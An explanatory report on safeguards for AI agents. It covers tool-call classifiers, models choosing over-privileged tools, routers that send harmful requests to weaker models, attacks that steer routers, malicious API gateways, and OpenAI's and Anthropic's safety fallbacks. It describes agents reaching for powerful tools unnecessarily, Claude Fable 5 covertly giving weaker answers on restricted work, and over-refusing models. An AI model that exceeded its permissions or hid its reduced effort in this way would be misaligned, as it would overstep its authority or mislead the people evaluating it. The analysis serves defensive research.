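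The first two figures are invented, but the 11% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls before it runs. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed the other 11%. Asking a person to approve every call is therefore a weak substitute for an automated check.

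A call check can also use information that a tool's risk score leaves out. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the role.

Checks can also be wrong. After improvements, Anthropic's classifier still missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge a proposed tool call from the request, the available tools and the earlier steps. It was 95.7% accurate on one test set but 73.8% accurate on another.

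Some checks also block legitimate work. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two such checks on calls that change data. One blocked 32.2% of the calls it reviewed, and in 8.1% of harmless sessions it never approved an action that the user had authorised. The other blocked 7.1% of calls and had no such sessions.

Those figures come from different tests than Li and colleagues' results, so a direct comparison would be unfair. Still, the full reranker, including its rule filter, omitted needed risky tools far more often than either check refused an authorised call outright. The agent also gets a signal when a call is blocked, so it can look for another way or ask the user. It gets no such signal when a tool is missing from the search results, although it may still find the tool if it can search again.

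Checking calls doesn't remove the need to select tools. *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) found that agents completed 32.1% of tasks when they could see every tool and 85.7% when they saw only those needed for the next step. The filter that chose those tools relied on exact records of what each tool in an artificial library requires and produces, so the gain in a real library could be smaller.

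### Will the model choose the safer tool?

If the assistant model reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job, exposing it to more powerful ones would matter less. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether models do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 tasks. Each task had three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could complete it. The first attempt with each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

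Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in less than 10%. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce this behavior. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but it also raised the rate of choosing powerful tools unnecessarily from 50.4% to 60.7%.

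Another option is to leave the tools visible and label how powerful they are, as Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues did in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They added a category and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description in the same 544 tasks. For the large Qwen3.5 model, the labels halved how often it chose a powerful tool early, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But they mostly delayed the choice, since the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool at any point only fell from 77.2% to 73.0%.

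Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool reduced that share to 39.3%. The model then completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Labels still worked on two smaller models when 30% of the label values were random. This suggests that labels can tolerate some honest errors, but also that models would follow deliberately false labels.

### Showing a tool only after authorisation

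For the help desk, a small λ makes sense when two tools do almost the same job, such as issuing a one-time code and switching off two-step login. A fixed cap on risky tools is harder to justify, because a tool's safety often depends on what has already happened. For example, switching off two-step login is dangerous until the user's identity has been checked.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a filter that shows a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step has recorded the required authorisation. At the help desk, the tool for switching off two-step login would stay hidden until the identity check had succeeded. This would enforce the rule in passage C even if the document search missed that passage.

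In a controlled benchmark, the filter stopped planted instructions from triggering the hidden tools, and agents still completed tasks that required authorisation. The filter failed when an attacker could forge the authorisation, for example if the software accepted a sentence in an email as proof of identity. It also depends on someone writing the correct condition for each risky tool.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) combines filtering the tools visible to an agent with checking its calls. When a user requests a summary, the software might make only reading tools visible, and it can reject calls to any others. It can also limit which records a call may access. The help desk would need this limit even with Iyer and Babu's filter, which doesn't check a call's arguments once the tool is visible. Otherwise, an employee could pass the identity check and then have two-step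 login switched off on a colleague's account.

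## What happens when a router sends a request to the wrong model?

At the help desk, the router first chooses which model will use the agent's tools, and its purpose is to save money. Rules about which tools the agent can use don't determine that choice. If the router picks a model that refuses less reliably, the reply won't show that the other model would have refused.

### A threshold set by the budget

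The help desk's router sends a request to the large model if the request's score reaches the threshold α. Companies often choose α to fit a budget. They score a sample of past requests and set α so that only the share they can afford to send to the large model reaches it.

Suppose the help desk can afford the large model for 20% of requests, and ten sample requests score 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.35, 0.41, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.72. With a threshold α of 0.5, the router sends the last two to the large model. If the company halves the budget, α rises to about 0.6 and the request at 0.58 moves to the small model, whether or not that model handles it safely.

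Setting the threshold from a sample of requests works only if the sample resembles real traffic. Shafran and colleagues aimed to send half of all requests to the stronger model. When they set the threshold with Chatbot Arena conversations, about 98% of their exam questions and school maths problems went to the stronger model, which wastes money. If the sample contained unusually hard requests, most real requests would go to the weaker model instead.

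Even with a well-calibrated threshold, a router sorts requests by difficulty, not danger. If someone asks the help desk for an email that tricks staff into giving up their passwords, either of its models could write it. The request is short and looks easy, so the router probably sends it to the small model. The two models may differ in how reliably they refuse such requests, but the router's score doesn't measure that.

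### Where harmful requests go

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) put 50 harmful requests from AdvBench through three of the *RouteLLM* routers. The routers chose between a stronger model, GPT-4o, and a weaker one, Mistral-7B, both old by now. Mistral-7B failed against every attack. GPT-4o blocked all the plain requests and one type of jailbreak, but a persuasion-based type succeeded 60% of the time.

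Most of the harmful requests went to Mistral-7B. The router used in the main tests sent only 4% of them to GPT-4o, although it sent every simple arithmetic problem there.

The harm rate of a two-model system is the average of the two models' rates, weighted by the share of requests each receives:

harm rate = s × h_strong + (1 − s) × h_weak

Here s is the share of harmful requests that go to the stronger model, and each h is one model's harm rate on the requests it receives. The table applies the formula to the plain AdvBench requests. The last column is hypothetical and combines the same shares with the failure rates from OpenAI's biology jailbreak test, which were 2.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Luna.

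| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model | Harm rate, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B | Harm rate, Astra and Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 96% | 25.3% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% | 24.3% |
| Llama-based classifier | 48% | 52% | 14.9% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 14.5% |
| Stronger model only | 100% | 0% | 2.7% |

The matrix-factorisation router compares a request's embedding with a learned numerical profile of each model. Both this router and the BERT router did much worse than a coin toss. Luna refuses far more often than Mistral-7B did, but a router that behaved like the one in the first row would still give the newer system a harm rate about nine times Astra's.

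The share s covers only harmful requests, so a company that sends half of its traffic to the large model can't infer that half of the harmful requests go there.

Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon. One chose between two Llama 3 models and sent 69.3% of the harmful requests to the larger one. The other chose between two Claude models and sent only 10% to the stronger one. The study doesn't report how often the weaker model in each pair gave harmful answers, so the harm rates of these systems are unknown.

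The researchers suspect that the routers' training data caused the pattern, because 45 of the 48 harmful requests that went to Mistral-7B closely resembled training examples. But the paper is inconsistent about which model those examples favoured. The training data could have caused the pattern if people who asked harmful questions on Chatbot Arena voted for the model that answered over the one that refused, but the study didn't test this.

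Figures in *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) support the finding for two of the four routers tested. The matrix-factorisation router gave a set of 250 harmful prompts a median score of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 for three sets of ordinary questions. The BERT router's median was 0.42 for the harmful prompts and 0.51 to 0.59 for the ordinary questions. With either router, a threshold set at the median of any ordinary set would therefore send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weaker model. For the other two routers, whether the harmful prompts scored lower depended on which ordinary set they were compared with.

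The formula roughly matches the results of the same study. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the 250 prompts, and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, did so for 76.0%. If each model receives half of the prompts, the formula predicts 43.2%. With that split, the four routed systems gave harmful answers to between 40.4% and 45.2% of the prompts.

### Control-plane integrity

A router can also fail because somebody has written a request to mislead it. Shafran and colleagues use "control plane" to mean the software that decides which models run, and "control-plane integrity" to mean that adversarial requests can't subvert its decisions.

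To make this testable, the operator writes a policy as a predicate, which is a statement that is either true or false of a given list of requests and model choices. The researchers' example limits the share of n requests that go to the stronger model:

(1/n) Σ I(iⱼ) ≤ ε

I(iⱼ) is 1 if request j goes to the stronger model and 0 if it goes to the weaker one. With ε = 0.2 and 100 requests, the predicate is true if at most 20 requests go to the stronger model. An attacker who makes the predicate false has broken the policy, regardless of how the models answer.

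This policy protects only the budget. If an attacker moved every harmful request to the weaker model, the share sent to the stronger one would fall and the predicate would stay true. A safety policy would need a different predicate, such as one requiring every request on a dangerous subject to go to an approved model. The definition allows such a predicate, but the operator would need a way to recognise dangerous requests, which a cost router doesn't provide. Some companies do use routing as a safeguard, although *False Floors* (2026) reports that evaluations of safety routing break down when the mix of requests changes.

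### Inputs that steer the router

Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers, each set to send about half of its requests to the stronger model. Specially prepared inputs raised that share to between 88% and 100%, depending on the router and the questions. The answers were generally no worse, because the models that received the requests could handle the unusual text that had misled the router.

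The researchers then tried the same inputs on commercial routers without knowing how the routers worked. On Unify, 79% to 91% of the requests that would have gone to a cheap model went to GPT-4o instead, and the total cost rose by about 70%. NotDiamond was more robust, with only 15% to 21% of such requests moving. On OpenRouter, some inputs moved every request to GPT-4o and raised the cost more than eightfold, while others had no effect.

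A fourth service, Martian, seemed to ignore the customer's list of models and send everything to the same one, so the researchers excluded it and told the company about the problem. They ran these tests around the end of 2024, and the services may have changed since.

A perplexity limit, which filters out odd-looking text, caught 97% of the steering inputs for one router and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary requests. The researchers then prepared more natural-looking inputs, and the same limit caught none of them. The new inputs steered the routers about as well as the old ones.

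They also suggest looking for users whose requests reach the stronger model unusually often. That could expose somebody running up a company's costs, but not a user who sends a few harmful requests to the weaker model.

### Steering harmful requests to the weaker model

Most of Shafran and colleagues' tests steered requests towards the stronger model, which is expensive but not obviously dangerous. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested steering towards the weaker model, using their 250 harmful prompts. The table shows the most effective attack on each router, and the last column applies the weighted average to the share of prompts that reached the weaker model.

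| Router | Sent to the weaker model under attack | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers under attack | Formula's prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 96.2% | 42.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similarity to past requests | 72.6% | 45.2% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-based classifier | 67.0% | 40.4% | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| BERT classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% | 50.7% |

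Without an attack, about half of the prompts went to each model, because the researchers set each threshold at the median score of the harmful prompts. A company would calibrate on ordinary traffic, so more of the harmful prompts might reach the weaker model even without an attack. Kassem and colleagues' matrix-factorisation router sent 96% of plain harmful requests to the weaker model with no attack, so an attacker would gain little by manipulating such a router.

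Steering requests to a weaker model was generally harder than steering them to a stronger one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest this is because adding text to a request tends to make it look more complex. Two of the three attacks on the Llama-based router had the opposite of their intended effect, sending slightly more of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o.

RerouteGuard introduces a detector of the same name that checks requests before they reach the router. It pairs each new request with four ordinary ones, judges whether the two requests in each pair belong to the same category, and blocks the new request if most comparisons mark it as adversarial. The detector was over 99% accurate and took about nine milliseconds.

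The paper gives the detector's average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. If one request in 1,000 is an attempt to steer the router, the detector could wrongly block up to 25 or 40 requests for every real attempt. It was 96% accurate on a separate set of complex but legitimate requests, so it would block about 4% of the requests that most need the stronger model.

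Attackers with full knowledge of the router and the detector still succeeded in 26% to 32% of attempts. The detector's tests also used ordinary questions, not the 250 harmful prompts, so its effect on safety attacks is uncertain. The detector relies on signs of steering, which are absent when the router sends a plain harmful request to the weaker model because the request looks easy.

### Gateways between the agent and the model

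Users can steer their own requests, but steering someone else's requires access to it on its way to the router. Third-party gateways, also called relays or API routers, have that access. They offer models from many companies through one address and one bill. They can save developers work, and some charge less than the models' makers.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a gateway that receives an agent's request, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's credentials, forwards the request and passes back the reply. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so every prompt, reply and tool call is readable there. If the gateway alters a tool call, the agent runs the altered version. The risk is greatest for coding agents, which can run commands on a developer's computer.

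Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid gateways from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen gateways touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned. Two gateways used triggers designed to evade detection, so a short test could miss them.

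These gateways are probably riskier than those a large company would choose. But Liu and colleagues found that no model provider uses cryptography to guarantee that a reply reaches the customer unaltered. They also set up poorly secured decoy gateways and saw 401 sessions in which a coding agent was already running autonomously. A harmful command could run in such a session before anyone reviewed it.

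The more recent *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 better-established gateways that offer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and confirmed no malicious code or other injected content in 3,332 replies. The requests were harmless and self-contained, and the researchers didn't run any tools, so the test could have missed attacks that depend on credentials or long sessions.

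The researchers did find that four gateways returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. All the calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five gateways also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The gateways could have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently.

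### Has the gateway changed the model?

A gateway can also pass a request to a different model from the one the customer chose. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* and found undisclosed model substitutions and poorer memory of long conversations. Memory may suffer because a gateway drops earlier messages to save tokens. At the help desk, the retriever could find an instruction to check the caller's identity and the gateway could later drop it.

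Wu and colleagues looked for model substitution by comparing the gateways' answers to factual and reasoning questions with those from the official services. Seven of the ten cheaper gateways gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst result was 41% correct for Claude Opus 5, while the official service scored 100%.

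Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a gateway switched models, because added instructions or different settings can also change answers, and a switch can leave the score looking normal. In simulations where Luna replaced Astra in a quarter of the answers, the test raised a flag only 4.0% of the time. In OpenAI's results on biology jailbreaks, the harm rate was 2.7% for Astra and 26.2% for Luna, so the same replacement would raise the rate to about 8.6% (0.75 × 2.7% + 0.25 × 26.2%). A customer could therefore receive a system about three times as likely to answer those jailbreaks and see no clear change in accuracy.

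Substitution can also distort safety research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial gateways that 187 academic papers had used. The researchers tested 24 model connections from three of these gateways, and 45.83% failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly lower than the official models' scores to nearly twice as high. A published safety result from such a gateway may therefore describe a different model from the one named in the paper. However, the identity check is probabilistic, and the test results cover only three gateways.

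### The LiteLLM compromise

A company can avoid outside gateways by running its own, but it then depends on whoever supplies the software. Companies can run a gateway with LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects programs to many models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, on 24 March 2026. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

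The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a website that didn't belong to LiteLLM. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (March 2026) describes how that firm first reported the problem to PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write that their team and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC that day.

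Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were unaffected, because it pinned its components to specific versions. Developers who had never chosen LiteLLM could still have installed a malicious version, because other agent software installs the package automatically. The malicious code was designed to steal secrets. It ran inside software that handles model choices and replies, though none of these accounts describes it changing either one.

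An agent's own software can limit some of the damage from a bad gateway. Wu and colleagues recommend that the software reject any tool call the request didn't permit and inspect the rest before running them. The help desk could block an unauthorised command this way, but it still couldn't reliably tell from a single reply which model had written it.

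## Can a router serve as a safety control, and who can see it act?

Some companies use routers to improve safety rather than to save money. In safety routing, a classifier scans the conversation, and the software sends any request it flags as sensitive or risky to a different model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built safety routing into widely used products.

A safety router can fail by missing a harmful request or by switching a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The weighted average used for cost routers applies here too, with recall R as the share of harmful requests that goes to the fallback model, the one that takes over:

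harm rate = R × h_fallback + (1 − R) × h_main

In an invented example, the main model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests, the fallback model does so for 2%, and the router's classifier catches 80% of these requests (its recall). The harm rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, and more than half of it comes from the requests that the classifier missed. An outsider judging a safety router would therefore need its recall and the fallback model's results on the same kind of request. The classifier's precision shows what share of the rerouted requests were harmless and didn't need the fallback model.

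### ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

In late September 2025, after strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model, OpenAI explained a safety router it had begun testing in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a chat involved sensitive and emotional topics. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

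Users therefore had to suspect a switch before they could learn of it. Turley didn't mention an on-screen notice or a log that users or outside testers could check afterwards.

In October, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) gave "signs of acute distress" as an example of what triggers the router. For users who had chosen the automatic setting or a model without extended reasoning, OpenAI would now send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, so that help came sooner.

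Whether that was a good change depends on how well the fast model handles distress. In the GPT-5 system card's jailbreak tests, the fast model gave unsafe answers more often than the reasoning model. But OpenAI's October work on ChatGPT's default model greatly improved its answers to people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, which is some evidence in favor of the change. Neither the statement nor the October document gives an error rate for the router, so outsiders can't tell how often it missed someone in distress or switched someone who was only discussing a sad film.

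### Cyber requests sent from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's next safety router instead sent risky requests to a less capable model, so that any help an attacker received would be less useful.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't sure the label fit but applied it as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether that content is harmful or could easily be used in an attack. OpenAI used the results to route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to decide which accounts to investigate.

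Unlike the ChatGPT router, this monitor has published error rates.

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier: is this about cybersecurity? | over 90% | not published |
| Reasoning monitor, users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning monitor, the model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard prompts, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous prompts (a recall of 77.8%), and almost two-thirds of its flags were wrong. It probably does better on everyday traffic. Both stages have to catch a request, so if their errors were independent, a first stage with 90% recall would lower the combined recall to about 70% (0.90 × 0.778).

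Precision could still be low on everyday traffic. Dangerous requests are rare there, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more false flags than correct ones, as with the detectors for planted documents and router steering.

Skilled attackers could also get past the monitor. With the monitor set to block content, outside experts spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that it wrongly allowed and found 132 confirmed cases. In a separate campaign, testers found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they received. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that, with repeated attempts, worked on most of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening but that its safeguards as a whole were sufficient.

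It is less clear how much protection the fallback model added, because the evidence that it was less capable than GPT-5.3-Codex is mixed. The closest published comparison to the fallback model, which received the rerouted traffic, is GPT-5.2 Thinking. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.2 Thinking completed 47% of the scenarios, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. But in network attack challenges run by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% and GPT-5.3-Codex in 86%. GPT-5.2 Thinking also did slightly better in Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular used different agent software for the two models, which could explain some of the difference.

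### What Codex users saw

The system card disclosed the rerouting on the day of release, but at least some users learned of it from their own logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer reported that Codex had become slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. According to a follow-up message, the rerouting returned even after the customer had verified their identity with OpenAI.

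In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted what appears to be a company statement that notices about rerouting were still planned. The notices existed by April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's documentation, describes an on-screen message and a field in the response log that names the model. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests, regardless of topic.

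The same post lists work that users said had triggered false flags, including login code, programs that read network traffic, and security tests of a developer's own software. One user was rearranging an interface, and another was speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition. The help desk's staff would probably have been falsely flagged too, because maintaining two-step login involves similar code.

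OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. A commenter under a Hacker News post by usefulposter blamed some of the flags on a bug that seemed to have been fixed, but a single comment is weak evidence. OpenAI hasn't published the share of rerouted requests that were harmless, and it can't be estimated from complaints because people who never notice a switch don't complain.

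OpenAI later moved away from automatic switching. For GPT-5.6, it describes an extra safety check that delays the answer, then either lets it continue or withholds it. Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model that doesn't use the check, and OpenAI says this check won't silently switch models in Codex. For developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary loss of access and error messages, which developers can't mistake for normal answers. It doesn't mention another model answering instead.

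### How Claude Fable 5 falls back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a visible model switch for cybersecurity and biology requests. Classifiers check every request, and if one fires, an Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the current triggers for Fable 5 and 5.1: offensive hacking techniques, much biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a few tasks in developing advanced language models. Opus 5 takes over for biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 for hacking.

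The classifiers also read material that other parts of the pipeline send to the model, including files, stored memories and search results, so a retriever can cause a change of model. If an employee asked the help desk about a slow laptop and the search returned a technical report on malware, that report could set off the cyber classifier even though the question was harmless. An attacker might be able to force a switch the same way by planting a page full of hacking terms, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

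In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

Developers whose software calls the model through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they ask for one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a successful response with a code for "refusal" and often no text. If the help desk's software checked only for errors, the employee might see a blank reply.

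With fallback switched on, the API log is much more informative than what ChatGPT users had in 2025. It records which model answered, every attempt, and where the response switched from one model to another, usually with the policy area that caused the switch. Recording the switch point is useful because some answers contain text from two models. If the classifier fires while Fable is streaming a reply, Opus continues from the partial text.

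After a switch, the API stores the result for about an hour and can send later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no handover mark in the log because Fable never received the request, so it never refused. An investigator who counted only the marks would miss these replies, and would need to check the list of attempts as well.

The design also errs on the side of caution when the fallback model is overloaded. The customer gets the refusal instead of Fable's answer to the blocked request.

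Anthropic publishes no recall or precision for these classifiers. It says, without giving figures, that false positives are lowest for biology, reasoning extraction and language-model development, and it charges customers for refusals in those areas. In one benchmark, the classifiers switched 20.9% of coding trials to Opus 4.8, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the switches were warranted.

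### The limits that Anthropic first kept hidden

At first, when Fable 5 detected restricted language-model development work, such as building the systems that train large AI models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. No other model took over, so there was no switch to report. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card, where readers found it within hours of release. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

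Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the reaction. Critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Others objected to the restriction, hidden or not. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

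A day after the release, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. The company said a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason.

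The concern about probing is reasonable, because an attacker who can see the switch knows when an attempt has failed and can reword the request and try again. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* advises honest developers to describe their work as defensive to avoid being flagged, and a dishonest user could write the same description.

But hidden limits make outside evaluation less accurate, and the 0.03% figure is misleading for evaluators. A researcher measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would ask almost only the kind of questions that trigger the limits. Suppose the model can solve 80% of the tasks in such a test, but hidden limits apply to half of them and cut its success on those to 40%. The researcher would report the model's ability as 60%. They couldn't detect the mistake from the answers or the log, and would underestimate how capable the model is of dangerous work.

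Visible refusals can distort a test too, but a tester can find and remove them. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains software for running such tests. The institute's *Fallbacks* warns that a blocked request typically scores zero, just like a task the model couldn't do. The software can stop a test when a refusal occurs or record which replies came from a fallback model, but it couldn't record hidden limits.

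### Fewer biology fallbacks, but how many misses?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the safeguard. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Users should now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus.

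That is a large gain for ordinary users, but we can infer little about recall from it. Suppose the old classifier switched 1,000 requests, of which 50 were dangerous. An 85% cut leaves 150 switches. Those could include all 50 dangerous requests, or only 25, with Fable now answering the other 25. Precision rises from 5% to 33% in the first case and to 17% in the second.

A classifier that blocks nearly all biology misses few plain requests about dangerous biology, so the update could reduce recall far more than it could improve it. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often. OpenAI published the recall of its cyber monitor, including the unflattering figures, though a company might fear that publishing such numbers would help attackers.

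Safety routing has since spread to more of Anthropic's models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a switch from Opus 5 or 5.5 to Opus 4.8 for risky cyber requests. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use biology and some language-model development. Because Opus 5 both serves as a fallback and has its own, knowing that a user chose "Opus" is not enough to know which model answered.

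### What should a safety router be compared with?

Even a router with good recall may be unnecessary if one safe model could handle every request. Researchers therefore compare routers with the best single model. *False Floors* shows that how they choose that model can determine the result of the comparison. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's routers, the ones in the study predict how likely each model in a pool is to give a harmful answer to a request, then pick the model with the lowest predicted harm.

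In an invented example, a company has past test results on fraud and violence, and new requests arrive about weapons. On the past tests, model X gave harmful answers 10% of the time and model Y 12%, so the company would choose X. On the weapons requests, X's rate is 20% and Y's is 14%. A router with a rate of 17% does better than X, the model the company would have used. But a researcher who picks the best model after seeing the weapons results would compare the router with Y and conclude that the router failed.

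The study measured this advantage of hindsight on HELM Safety, a public set of results from 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. It repeatedly trained a router on some categories and tested it on others. The table shows the average share of harmful answers for pools of different sizes.

| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen with the test results | Router | Best single model, chosen on the training data |
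|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

At every size, the router does worse than the model in the second column and better than the one in the last column. Only the model in the last column could be chosen in advance, since the one in the second column is picked in hindsight. With 44 models, the hindsight pick looks perfect because some model happened to give no harmful answers in each group of test requests.

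A companion experiment compared two ways of dividing the data. When the researchers held out whole categories for testing, choosing the comparison model on the test data overstated its performance by 0.045 to 0.113, so it appeared to avoid 4.5 to 11.3 more harmful answers per 100 requests. When they divided the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the overstatement was only 0.003 to 0.030. The best model on one random part of the data is usually close to the best on another random part, but not on a new category.

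### How little the routers gained

The fair comparison doesn't show that routing by request works either. The average gains in the table were 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, but the median gain was zero. On the held-out categories, the router usually sent every request to the same model the company would have chosen without it. Where the router did better, 98.2% of the gain with two models, and all of it with larger pools, came from picking a better single model for every request.

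On familiar kinds of requests, tested with random splits, the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average. It could recognise a request's category, and its training data showed how each model handled that category. A safety router might therefore be worth using if its traffic closely resembles its training data. But companies also want protection against kinds of misuse they haven't seen, and the router's advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

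Routing would also have prevented few harmful outcomes for agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools and encounter planted instructions, a perfect router that chose the model before the task began would have prevented at most two harmful outcomes per 100 tasks. The benefit was small because one model was already nearly perfect on this benchmark. A router could help more with a pool of models that have different weaknesses, but the study's data contained no natural example of such a pool.

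The size of the hindsight effect is less certain than its direction. The study counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it. With 44 models and held-out categories, the advantage was 0.113 under that rule but 0.012 with the GPT judge alone. Copyright requests made up 100 of the 393 requests, and removing them cut the extra penalty for held-out categories in two-model pools from 0.041 to 0.011. The effect met the study's pre-set test on three of seven safety datasets.

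Counting only harmful answers can also reward a model for refusing too much. The least harmful model in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A router that sent every request to that model would get an excellent harm score but frustrate many users by refusing harmless requests.

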